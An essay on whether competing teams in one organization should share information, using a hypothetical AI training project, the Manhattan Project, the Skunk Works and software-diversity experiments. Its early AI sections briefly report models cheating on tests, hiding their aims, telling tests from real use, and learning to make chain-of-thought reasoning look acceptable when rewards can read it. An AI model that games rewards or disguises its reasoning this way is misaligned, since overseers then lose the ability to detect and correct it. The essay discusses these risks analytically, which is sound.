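# Information firewalls and information sharing between competing teams in one organization

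## Rival teams in one organization and the information between them

Organizations that face a hard technical problem sometimes set several teams to solve it at the same time and keep the best result. The United States has developed fighter aircraft and built the atomic bomb this way. Whoever runs such an effort has to decide how much the teams may learn about one another's work before the final choice. Teams that learn nothing will repeat mistakes a rival has already corrected, but full sharing may lead them all to the same approach, so that one mistake can make every team fail.

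Suppose an AI project has two teams, each training a model for the same purpose, and the project's leaders will release only the better one. Halfway through, one team discovers a flaw in its training method. The flaw does not lower the model's test scores, and may even raise them, but it gives the team a reason to distrust the model. The other team's method may have the same flaw. Should the first team tell the other?

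### How a model is trained, and how the training can go wrong

A large AI model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that represents its strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that the training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that the model picks up patterns from data instead of following written instructions. In the first stage, pretraining, a language model is trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In the next stage, post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), or they let it attempt tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour earned a high reward (reinforcement learning). Each task comes in an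 "environment", a piece of software that sets the task and computes the reward.

Training strengthens what the reward measures, which can differ from what the developers wanted. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview lists several sources of misalignment. Some leave visible traces in the post-training data, such as an environment that rewards the model for cheating on a test. A reader of that data would not notice others, such as a bad habit from pretraining that later training never removed, or a lopsided mix of examples that are each harmless alone. A model could also, in principle, hide its aims and deliberately produce innocent-looking data. Testing the finished model is of limited help. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, test results before release do not reliably predict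 risk in real use, and models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

The Anthropic report also describes a real flaw similar to the imagined one. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intent. This check is much less useful if the reward depends on the reasoning text, because the model may then learn to make that text look acceptable. A technical error gave the reward code in some environments access to the chain of thought. It affected about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos Preview, in computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the final model's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on the model's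 ability to keep secrets.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a commentary by the outside AI safety group Redwood Research, offers what it calls wild speculation about how the same error got into three models. It suggests that many groups were building environments in parallel, each could make the mistake independently, and nobody had the job of checking them all. It adds that future models could partly inherit the effect if developers start them off with the earlier models' reasoning. Keeping groups apart would not prevent mistakes they make independently, though it might well stop a flaw from being passed on through reused data. Neither the groups in Redwood's guess nor the three models were rivals for one slot, so the episode illustrates how a flaw can spread but not how two competing teams would have fared.

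### The basic terms

Parallel teams each attempt the whole of the same problem. Most teams in most organizations divide the labour instead. If one designs the wing and another the engine, they have to talk constantly or the parts will not fit. Parallel teams could finish without communicating at all. Iferd and Schubert (2017), in *Governing Innovation Projects in Firms*, argue that the usual warning that competition inside firms kills knowledge sharing fails to separate competition between projects from cooperation between departments. A firm can have its research and marketing departments cooperate closely and still run several projects against each other. The rival projects let the firm explore many options quickly and create strong incentives to perform, but the teams share less with each other and the firm duplicates costs.

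A selector, which can be a person, committee or test, then has to choose among the teams' results. Sommer and Loch (2004), in *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, use "selectionism" to mean pursuing several approaches independently and picking the best one afterwards. They contrast it with trial and error, in which people adjust their actions and targets as new information comes in. Selectionism depends heavily on the selector. If the committee in the AI project has only test scores to go by, and the flaw does not show up in them, a second model adds another candidate without improving the committee's ability to judge.

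An information firewall is a rule or physical arrangement that stops one team from learning specified things about another team's work. A firewall can be partial. For example, it might block code but let teams see each other's scores. Cross-pollination is the exchange of results, methods, code, data or people between parallel teams while the work is under way. It can lead to convergence, in which teams that see each other's work come to pursue the same approach.

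A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly separate efforts fail for the same reason. This can happen without any contact between the teams, for example when two of them buy the same faulty part or learn the same wrong rule at university. Failure correlation is how much one team's failure raises the chance that another team will fail on the same problem. Even a small correlation affects whether parallel teams are worth their cost.

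### Nelson's case for doing the work twice

The best-known argument that putting two teams on one problem need not be wasteful comes from Richard Nelson, an economist who studied Air Force research policy at the RAND Corporation. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects most clearly when the technical advance sought is large, there is considerable uncertainty about which alternative is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. A 1961 follow-up paper contains a small worked example, which Scherer (2011) sets out in full in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

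The Air Force wants a new fighter and cannot tell which design will work well. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4, the design proves good and needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. With probability 0.6, it proves poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds *n* prototypes side by side, then finishes a good one if there is one and a poor one otherwise. All *n* are poor with probability 0.6^*n*, so the expected cost in millions of dollars is 10*n* + 50 + 50 × 0.6^*n*, and the expected time in months is 40 + 30 × 0.6^*n*. The last column of the table adds Nelson's assumption that each month of delay is worth $1 million.

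| Prototypes | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost with delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 64% | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 78% | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 87% | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 92% | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

Developing two prototypes costs less and takes less time than developing one, because having a second often lets the Air Force avoid finishing a poor design. When delay is also counted as a cost, three prototypes are best.

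These results depend on the term 0.6^*n*, which assumes that the prototypes fail independently. If the two designs were instead always both good or both poor, two prototypes would cost $100 million and take 58 months, and the extra $10 million would bring no benefit. With independent designs, the second has a three in five chance of being poor, whatever happens to the first. If a much weaker link raised that chance to two in three when the first is poor, the cost saving would disappear, although the Air Force would still gain about six months.

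Scherer, who worked on the same problem in the 1960s, objects that Nelson's example treats delay as a cost per month. A buyer who finishes late loses the stream of benefits from the finished product, and the size of that stream should determine how much to spend on speed. He also says Nelson leaves out the obvious alternative of trying designs one after another. Building up to three prototypes in series, and stopping at the first good one, costs $80.4 million on average, less than any row of the table, but takes 65.7 months. So parallel work mainly saves time, and it is worthwhile when a success would be very valuable.

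His own results from that period bear more directly on firewalls. The case for working in series gets stronger if teams can apply lessons from a finished project to the next one, and the case for parallel work gets stronger if teams learn from each other while their projects run. Neither effect appears in Nelson's example, where the prototypes share no defects and work on one yields no lessons for the others.

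The atomic bomb programme faced the kind of uncertainty Nelson had in mind. According to Scherer, officials at first backed five ways of producing the bomb's fissionable material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and the methods changed rank several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuge separation was considered one of the best prospects in December 1941, but less than a year later the authorities had cancelled its production plant. Two of the surviving methods, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, together produced the material for the Hiroshima bomb, so the selector need not always pick a single winner. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, list three benefits of keeping several approaches alive until a clear choice is possible: better information for the decision, open options, and a hedge against an unsatisfactory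 outcome. The hedge loses the most value if the approaches share a weakness.

Evidence from ordinary firms fits Nelson less well. Iferd and Schubert analysed 478 observations from a 2011 survey of German firms and found that competition between projects was associated with more efficient innovation when the innovations were incremental. For radical innovations, collaboration between departments did better, whereas Nelson's conditions would suggest rival projects for large advances. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the survey measured how far a firm promoted competition between its projects. That is a loose proxy for several teams attempting one problem, and it does not show what those teams told each other.

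### What can pass between the teams

The leaders of the imagined AI project can let some kinds of information pass between the teams and block others, instead of choosing only between a complete firewall and none.

- Scores on the selector's tests. A score shows who is ahead and nothing about how. Even so, a team that gets scores often enough can tune its model to the test. Anthropic warns that repeated adjustment against an evaluation can spoil it in much the same way as training on it directly, and for that reason keeps its outermost layer of monitoring and audits out of the process of developing fixes.
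- Reports of failure. These can be very short ("check whether your reward code can read the reasoning"), or they can come with a diagnosis and a repair.
- Methods, as a written or spoken description. The receiving team has to rebuild the thing itself, and may catch an error while doing so or add one.
- Code, which works at once and brings its bugs along.
- Data, including environments and text that earlier models wrote. Some of Anthropic's fine-tuning data came from transcripts of previous models.
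- Trained models. A team that builds on another team's weights starts with everything in them, including faults that nobody has noticed.
- Staff. People who change teams bring some of all the above, plus habits and hunches that no one ever wrote down, and they cannot unlearn any of it at the door.

The team with the flaw could therefore send a one-line warning, or its whole repaired training code, and these are very different acts.

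### The dilemma

The main argument for telling the second team about a defect that staff have already found is that the selector's tests may not reveal it. If the second team's model has the same defect and nobody warns them, the leaders may well release a model with a fault that others in the organization knew about. Working independently doesn't prevent this, because groups without contact can make the same mistake. A warning also takes little effort. Redwood estimates that noticing the Anthropic error in the earlier models would have taken a few person-hours. Withholding a known danger to preserve an experimental design seems hard to defend, especially when the product's failure could hurt people outside the organization.

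One argument against telling the second team about a flaw is that the first team's diagnosis may be wrong or its repair incomplete. Redwood warns that selecting against the reward hacking (earning the reward by a trick instead of doing the task) that developers see may push the model towards tricks they are less likely to see. If both teams adopt such a repair, both models will look clean but may carry the same hidden fault. A second team that knew nothing of the flaw might have avoided it by luck or removed it another way, and a difference in behaviour between the two models could then have alerted the selector. The project funded a second team to get that difference. A one-line warning also rarely stays that short, since engineers who hear of a problem will ask how the others solved it.

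The first team would most like to know whether the second team has the flaw, but a strict firewall stops it from finding out. Silence is dangerous if the second team has the flaw; otherwise, speaking loses much of its benefit and still risks convergence. The leaders face a similar problem because they have to write the rule before anyone knows what the flaws will be or which team will find them.

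Some of the variety among AI models now comes from separate companies training them with their own staff, code and data. Some proposals would merge AI development in Western countries into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this idea and very tentatively advises against it. A merger would remove the rival projects, though teams inside the merged project might still race each other. It would also remove the variety between companies, and any variety that replaced it would depend on how many teams the project ran and what information it let them share.

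## Firewalls for secrecy, for autonomy and for independence

An organization may separate one team from others to keep a secret, to free the team from the organization's usual procedures, or to keep its judgment independent of a rival team's. Each purpose requires withholding different information from different people, and only a firewall built for independence is meant to keep teams from making the same mistakes. The Manhattan Project used firewalls for secrecy, and Lockheed's Skunk Works used them mainly for autonomy, so their successes are weaker evidence for separating rival teams than they may seem.

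### Need to know in the Manhattan Project

Compartmentalization means giving each person only the information they need for their own task, usually to protect a secret. A spy or careless talker can then give away little. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the American atomic bomb programme from September 1942, imposed this rule on a workforce that reached nearly 130,000. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, Groves wrote that he made certain each member thoroughly understood his own part, "that, and nothing more". According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without the general's permission. The museum notes that many did not know they were making a bomb, which later limited how many could sign a petition about its use. At Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, the rule kept staff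 from learning how dangerous stored uranium could be.

The rule mostly separated people who had different jobs. It also separated some parallel teams, because several groups were trying rival ways to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope the bomb needed. A wall between two of these groups might have accidentally stopped one from copying the other's error, but it didn't protect them from errors in the orders that all the groups received from above.

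The Chicago laboratory, which worked on reactors for making plutonium, the other bomb material, received such an order in September 1942. It was to develop only cooling systems that could deliver usable quantities by the spring of 1944. Leo Szilard, one of its physicists, objected in *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), his notes for a talk with Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office. Szilard wrote that the order rested on a false premise and that some of the staff had disobeyed it. They kept one engineer working on a water-cooled design. The contractor, du Pont, adopted that design a few months later, when it gave up on the officially favoured helium cooling.

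Scientists used to talking freely resisted the rule. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, the director Robert Oppenheimer insisted on a weekly colloquium and other exchanges because he considered them essential to solving hard problems. The site stayed closed to outsiders, but inside it a physicist could hear about another group's difficulty and suggest an answer. Los Alamos had no rival until the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, so the colloquium did not threaten a second team's independence. It did put secrecy at risk, because open discussion gives a spy more to pass on. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British delegation, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union, though his own job in the theoretical division would have taught him a great deal anyway.

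### Szilard's complaint

Szilard had reason to feel shut out. *Leo Szilard*, a history page from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, recounts that he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In November 1940 the government gave Columbia University a uranium contract whose terms barred Szilard and his colleague Enrico Fermi from learning about a centrifuge that the Navy was supporting to enrich uranium.

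In his 1944 notes Szilard wrote that the most important loss from compartmentalization was probably the better methods it had kept people from discovering, though he could not measure that loss. The first of five specific losses he listed was the failure to see that a small bomb was possible. In 1939 he and a colleague had made measurements that bore on how readily uranium-235 splits. Harold Urey, also at Columbia, was working on how to separate that isotope from natural uranium. From the autumn of 1940 the two groups could not talk freely, and nobody worked out what the measurements would mean if uranium-235 could be separated. British physicists, who could discuss both subjects, realized that a small bomb was possible and told the American government in mid-1941.

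The other losses on the list were similar. Szilard did not learn until mid-1942 that Urey's project had uranium tetrafluoride, a compound from which magnesium could extract the metal cheaply, so the programme spent money on a worse process. Officials stopped him from talking to the physicist Edward Teller, and he said that it therefore took six months longer to realize how pure plutonium had to be. The restriction also delayed the theory of how to set off a bomb. At Westinghouse, engineers who knew what the centrifuge was for could not explain its importance to the colleagues whose goodwill they needed to get facilities.

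In December 1945 Szilard told a Senate committee that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, Leviero reported in the *New York Times* article *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. His "best guess" was that the bomb could have been ready around the spring of 1944.

The estimate is hard to accept as it stands. The failure to see that a small bomb was possible, which Szilard stressed to the senators, dates from 1940 and 1941, before the Army took over and long before Groves arrived. By March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had estimated that a bomb might need only about ten kilograms of uranium-235. American physicists could still talk freely then and for about six months afterwards, but they did not make the calculation. In his notes, Szilard also blames a shortage of money until December 1941. Delays in parallel work also do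 not simply add up, since a metal process that is ready six months early may have to wait for a reactor design. *Groves and the Scientists*, by the historian Goldberg (1995), points out that the scientists' contribution was crucial but only one of many critical components of the project.

Szilard was also a party to the dispute. In an interview held by the Nuclear Museum, Groves recalled a warning from James Conant, Bush's deputy, that Szilard wanted the scientists to run the project. Groves disliked Szilard, so his account needs some caution too. But some of Szilard's judgments in the notes turned out badly. He gave the gaseous diffusion plant at most an even chance of success, and it worked. He also wrote that no scientist in history had betrayed the government he worked for in wartime, while Fuchs was doing exactly that.

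The mechanism he described is still believable. In each of his examples, the restrictions stopped people from telling each other things that would have helped the work. But most of these people were doing different parts of a job, so the examples are good evidence of how firewalls affect divided work and weaker evidence of how they affect parallel teams.

### How thermal diffusion reached the Army

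The Navy's method of enriching uranium is a closer case because it competed with methods the Army was already funding. The physicist Philip Abelson developed it and needed little more than three nested pipes. Steam heated the innermost pipe, water cooled the next one, and uranium hexafluoride filled the gap of about a quarter of a millimetre between them. The lighter uranium-235 collected towards the top, where an operator could draw it off. Abelson began this work in 1940 and moved to the Naval Research Laboratory in 1941. The Navy wanted slightly enriched uranium for submarine reactors.

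President Roosevelt had the Navy excluded from the bomb programme in March 1942, but the programme's leaders still knew about the Navy's work on thermal diffusion. OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion* lists an evaluation by the government's Uranium Committee in 1940, reports to Bush and Conant in the summer of 1942, and a thorough review early in 1943. The 1943 reviewers calculated that a plant making a kilogram a day of 90% uranium-235 would need 21,800 columns of pipes, take 600 days to reach steady operation, and deliver nothing before 1946. They favoured expanding the work but did not consider it a replacement for gaseous diffusion.

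Abelson agreed that his method, thermal diffusion, could not sensibly go all the way to bomb-grade uranium, as he said in the Nuclear Museum's *Philip Abelson's Interview (1966)*. But it could do the first small part of the job cheaply and quickly, and another plant could do the rest. Eger Murphree, an oil-company engineer on the programme's executive committee, proposed something similar in 1943, with thermal diffusion replacing the lower stages of the gaseous diffusion plant. The committee turned him down.

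By the spring of 1944 the gaseous diffusion plant and the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge were both in serious trouble. Oppenheimer now saw that the Navy's columns could help the electromagnetic plant by enriching its uranium feed. If the feed contained 1.4% uranium-235 instead of 0.7%, the plant could make two grams at 80% in the time it had taken to make one gram at 40%. The Navy's columns could not produce enough feed that rich, but Oppenheimer wrote to Groves in late April that they might still raise the plant's output by 30 or 40%. Groves was not up to date on the Navy's work. In June he approved a plant with 2,142 columns, which became fully operational in March 1945.

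Abelson gave two accounts of how the news reached Los Alamos. In the 1966 interview, he said he had made sure that someone travelling there took a copy of his report, which Teller read and passed to Oppenheimer. In the Nuclear Museum's *Philip Abelson's Interview (2002)*, he said he was told to take a summary of the project to a theatre balcony at eight in the evening, where he met William Parsons, a naval officer from Los Alamos. These may be two memories of one handover. Oppenheimer also asked Conant for the Navy's reports in March 1944, and Conant sent them, so an official route existed for a senior person who thought to ask.

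Compartmentalization was partly to blame for the delay. Abelson had almost no contact with staff at the two Oak Ridge plants, partly because of a deliberate policy and partly, he said, because he had no time to chat. His superior, Ross Gunn, did not know in January 1943 that Chicago already had a working reactor, and Bush refused his request for reactor data. If more people had known both what the columns could do and what the electromagnetic plant needed, one of them might have connected the two earlier.

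But Bush, Conant and the reviewers had access to the information and still missed the opportunity. Like nearly everyone else, including Oppenheimer, they had considered the method only as a way to produce bomb-grade uranium by itself. Separating the teams did not prevent this shared mistake. Rivalry between the services made things worse. An article from the Naval Submarine League describes the Navy's research as isolated from the Army's programme and competing with it, and lifting the secrecy rule would not have ended the competition.

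By one estimate, the new plant shortened the production of uranium for the Hiroshima bomb by about a week. An earlier start would have saved more time. Groves later wrote that a bigger and better plant would have made an appreciable difference to production in June and July 1945. Nobody can say how much of that difference was lost because of secrecy.

The Navy's separation also had a benefit. Abelson recalled that the Army's people tried to stop his work after first seeing it, and Groves later refused an order for uranium hexafluoride until somebody reminded the Army that the Navy had invented the production process. The method survived because the Navy had its own use for the product and its own money, which the people who had rejected the method did not control. This benefit came from autonomy, and the Navy would have had it even if the two services had shared all their information.

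### Autonomy at the Skunk Works

In 1943 the Army Air Forces wanted a jet fighter quickly. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, an engineer at the aircraft company Lockheed, gathered a small group in a guarded circus tent next to a plastics factory in Burbank, California. The group built the prototype of the P-80 Shooting Star around a British engine in 143 days. The factory's smell reminded the staff of the "Skonk Works", a foul-smelling factory in a comic strip, and the group became known as the Skunk Works. It later produced the U-2 spy plane. Other companies now use "skunkworks" for any small unit with unusual freedom from its parent organization.

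Johnson wrote down fourteen rules for running it. Several concern access and reporting:

- The manager has almost complete control of the programme and reports to a division president or higher.
- The project restricts the number of people connected with it "in an almost vicious manner", and strictly controls access by outsiders.
- The team writes as few reports as possible, but records important work thoroughly.
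- The team and its military customer work closely together from day to day.
- Suppliers do more of the basic inspection themselves, with less duplication, and the contractor tests its own aircraft in flight.

Some of this served secrecy, since the work was often classified. Johnson's rules on reports and management were meant to protect the team's time and its right to decide, by keeping Lockheed's ordinary management and the military's paperwork away from the designers. Useful knowledge still reached the designers, who built their first aircraft around another country's engine and talked to their customer every day.

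The Skunk Works was separated from a bureaucracy, and no second Lockheed team was designing the same fighter. Its record is therefore not evidence that rival teams do better in isolation, though people sometimes infer this from it. When the Skunk Works did compete, against Northrop in the mid-1970s for the first stealth aircraft, the teams were kept apart because they belonged to different companies. A manager who forbids two internal teams to talk, but makes both file weekly reports and wait for approvals, gives them none of the autonomy that Johnson's rules were meant to protect.

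The record is hard to interpret even as evidence for autonomy. Johnson's group had a small, selected staff and a powerful manager as well as its freedom, so nobody can tell from its successes how much each contributed. Its successes are also easier to remember than its failures. The Skunk Works spent part of the 1950s on Suntan, a hydrogen-fuelled spy plane that never flew. Its D-21 drone flew four missions over China between 1969 and 1971, and none brought back usable photographs. Other companies set up imitations, and those that closed without a product are even less well remembered. A fair test would compare all such units, listed when they were founded, with similar projects that stayed inside the parent organization.

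A team with the autonomy to ignore the organization's standard methods may avoid an error that those methods spread to other teams, which gives whoever chooses between the teams more varied options. But autonomy can also remove checks. Johnson cut duplicate inspections, which might catch what a first inspection missed. He also let the contractor fly its own tests, because he believed that a company that stops testing soon loses the competence to design. As a result, fewer outsiders have a chance to notice a fault before the aircraft enters service.

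### Clean-room design

A hospital that has two radiologists read the same scan may ask the second to write down her finding before reading the first one's report. If she has already read it, her agreement is weaker evidence, because she may have deferred to him. This kind of firewall hides one judge's conclusion from the other while giving both full access to the problem.

Clean-room software design uses a stricter firewall to guard against claims of copyright infringement. In the early 1980s, several companies wanted to sell computers that could run programs written for the IBM PC. They needed their own version of its BIOS, the built-in program that starts the machine and connects other software to the hardware. Copyright protected the text of IBM's code but did not stop anyone from writing different code that did the same job. IBM had published its code in a manual, and a programmer who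 had read it would struggle to show that he had not copied a similar passage.

Phoenix Technologies, a software company, released its own version of IBM's BIOS in 1984. One group at the company studied IBM's BIOS and wrote a description of everything it did. A programmer who had never seen IBM's code then wrote a new BIOS from the description. The firewall blocked the code and let the description pass only from the group to the programmer. Copying requires access to the original, so if a court later found the two programs similar, Phoenix could answer that its programmer had never had access to IBM's code.

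Separation serves here as proof that two pieces of work had separate origins, so the company needs records showing who read what and which documents crossed the wall. An informal promise not to look would have carried little weight in court, even if everyone had kept it. Groves wanted to keep a secret and Johnson wanted to build an aircraft, and neither had to prove separate origins to a judge.

The strict procedure gives only limited protection against shared mistakes. The firewall keeps out slips in the original code that do not affect its behaviour, but a mistake in the description reaches the second group, which has no original to check it against. The description must also deliberately include some of the original's faults, because existing programs may depend on them and a compatible machine must reproduce them. The two groups do not work in parallel either, since the second cannot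 begin until the first has finished.

Another limit is that a firewall can rule out copying as the reason two results match, but not a shared specification or shared constraints. These can also lead both teams to make the same mistake. In a lawsuit between two chipmakers, Intel claimed that NEC had copied its microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a processor. For its defence, NEC had new microcode written under clean-room conditions, and parts of that resembled Intel's too. In 1989 the judge treated this as compelling evidence that the hardware and the task had forced the similarities. The resemblance helped NEC, but it would have disappointed someone who had paid for two versions in the hope that they would differ.

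### A test for a proposed firewall

When somebody proposes a firewall, the leaders of a project can ask which of the three purposes it serves and what it costs the other two. The usual costs differ by purpose:

| Main purpose | Cost to secrecy | Cost to autonomy | Cost to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | – | Security staff decide whom the team may meet and ask for help | All teams take their assumptions from the same few people at the top |
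| Autonomy | Security staff see less of what the team does | – | Outside inspectors have fewer chances to catch the team's errors |
| Independence | Each team must know the whole problem, so more people hold the whole secret | Somebody has to monitor and record the team's contacts | – |

Of the three purposes, secrecy and independence conflict most directly. Each parallel team needs to know the whole problem, while compartmentalization is meant to limit each person to a small piece of it. Secrecy can also make it harder to choose well between teams. Szilard argued that a useful scientific advisory group would have to cut across the different uranium projects, and that no such group could function under compartmentalization. The heads of three projects did sit on the executive committee that chose between approaches in 1942, but by his account they were too busy to know much about one another's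 work, and each held back from judging a project that competed with his own.

In the imagined AI project, the leaders might forbid the two teams to see each other's training code. The rule would help limit theft, because a spy in one team could get only that team's code. It would do little for independence if both teams start from the same data and take the same instructions from the leaders, and it would prevent the teams from sharing fixes. Leaders who want the rule for independence should be able to name an error it would stop and explain how that error would otherwise spread between the teams.

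## Whether separated teams fail independently

An organization that separates its teams to keep their failures apart relies on an argument in three steps:

1. Teams that cannot see each other's work make different mistakes.
2. Different mistakes seldom cause failures on the same problem.
3. So where one team fails, another team's result will usually survive.

Software researchers have tested whether people who work separately produce programs that fail independently. They had many people write the same program without contact with each other, ran all the programs on the same inputs, and counted how often several failed at once. Joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the programs had failed independently, though having several programs still helped.

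### What a small correlation costs

Suppose two teams each fail with probability *p*. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability *p*². Otherwise the answer also depends on the failure correlation *r*, which is 0 when one team's failure gives no information about the other's and 1 when the teams always fail together:

P(both fail) = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) is the gap between *p*², the joint risk of independent teams, and *p*, the joint risk of teams that always fail together. The correlation is the fraction of that gap the organization has to add to its estimate. For teams that each fail 10% of the time, the formula gives:

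| Correlation *r* | Chance that both fail | Chance that the second fails if the first has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.3, a second team still cuts the risk of total failure from 10% to 3.7%, but leaders who expected 1% have underestimated that risk almost fourfold. In Nelson's fighter example, a correlation of about 0.17 was enough to eliminate the cost saving from a second prototype.

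Correlation multiplies the chance of a joint failure most when failures are rare. If each team fails once in a thousand times and the correlation is only 0.01, both fail about 11 times in a million, compared with once in a million for independent teams. Organizations that pay for a second team because a failure would be a disaster are often in this position, since each team is already careful and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the correlation between their failures.

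The leaders of a project with two teams and one problem cannot measure *r*, because they see each team succeed or fail only once. To estimate it, they need evidence from settings where many people did the same work and researchers could check the results many times.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, without contact. A computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority output. The computer scientists Chen and Avizienis proposed the method in the 1970s, and engineers soon applied a two-version form of it to safety equipment. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. On the railway around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Some advocates hoped that,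 with voting, each version could be less reliable than a program used alone would need to be. One suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of the method. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification, originally from an aerospace company. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked fifteen geometric conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile.

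The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and answered questions only by e-mail to avoid giving hints in conversation. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Every program got a different 200, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared all 241 outputs of each program with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

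Six of the programs never failed, and only four failed on more than 0.1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. Distance between the students did not help much. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too.

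Some students made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if that angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but these students forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another because the rest of each program worked differently, but whenever the second failed, so did the first. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a poor understanding of geometry rather than to the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

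Whether teams made the same mistake was also a poor guide to whether their programs failed together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when the computer rounds. This shared mistake made programs fail together only eight times. But many of the faults that did cause joint failures looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the programs, and they caused failures together because the same unusual inputs exposed them. An organization that reviews its teams' work and finds no common error therefore cannot conclude that the teams will fail separately.

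Majority voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on average about 700 times in a million, while a group of three deciding by majority failed on average about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average group would have failed about once. These are averages over all possible groups, but a buyer gets only one group, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

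### The defenders of the method reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, rejected these findings. Around 1990, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly complained that the students had worked casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the shared faults. They pointed to their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which teams wrote six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only two were identical. Later testing found five more, of which two were identical.

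Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults but had never tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Unrelated faults can also cause joint failures, so the count does not show whether the programs failed independently. They also thought that UCLA's 64-page specification had prescribed so much of the design, including algorithms and intermediate results, that the programs had little room to differ. Their own specification had left the choice of algorithm open. A detailed specification prevents misunderstandings, but it also pushes every team towards the same design, which makes independent versions harder to achieve.

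Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. The reply was that the tests were only an entry check, that the students had tested their programs themselves, and that the resulting failure rates were lower than any UCLA had published. More testing might not have removed the correlation between failures. In a study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that made programs fail together, perhaps because testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

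Joseph also made an objection that is harder to dismiss: a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most versions make similar errors. If they fail in different ways, there is no majority and the system can detect the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has failed if it produces no output when someone needs one. Which side is right depends on how the system is used. A railway can stop its trains when the programs disagree, but an aircraft has to keep flying. The imagined AI project is more like the railway, because its leaders can hold back both models if the two behave differently.

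Knight and Leveson's use of students is a weakness, but the UCLA experiments also used students. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a participant with more than ten years of professional experience and a student with none made faults that caused their programs to fail on the same inputs. The strongest support for their result comes from a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. The group that ran it, which included Kelly, used a development method close to UCLA's and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. However, all these programs were small, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied.

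### Some cases are hard for everyone

Two NASA researchers had already explained why isolated programmers would fail together. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagine a large population of programmers who could write a given program. The proportion of their programs that would fail on an input is that input's difficulty, θ. If a manager hires two of these programmers at random and keeps them apart, their programs fail independently on any particular input, each with probability θ.

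Over many inputs, though, the failures are no longer independent, because θ varies. When one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, and so the other program is more likely to fail too. The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which always equals the square of the average difficulty plus its variance:

P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee therefore proved that separately developed programs fail independently only in that case. Their proof assumes the programmers are perfectly isolated, so a stricter firewall would not change the result.

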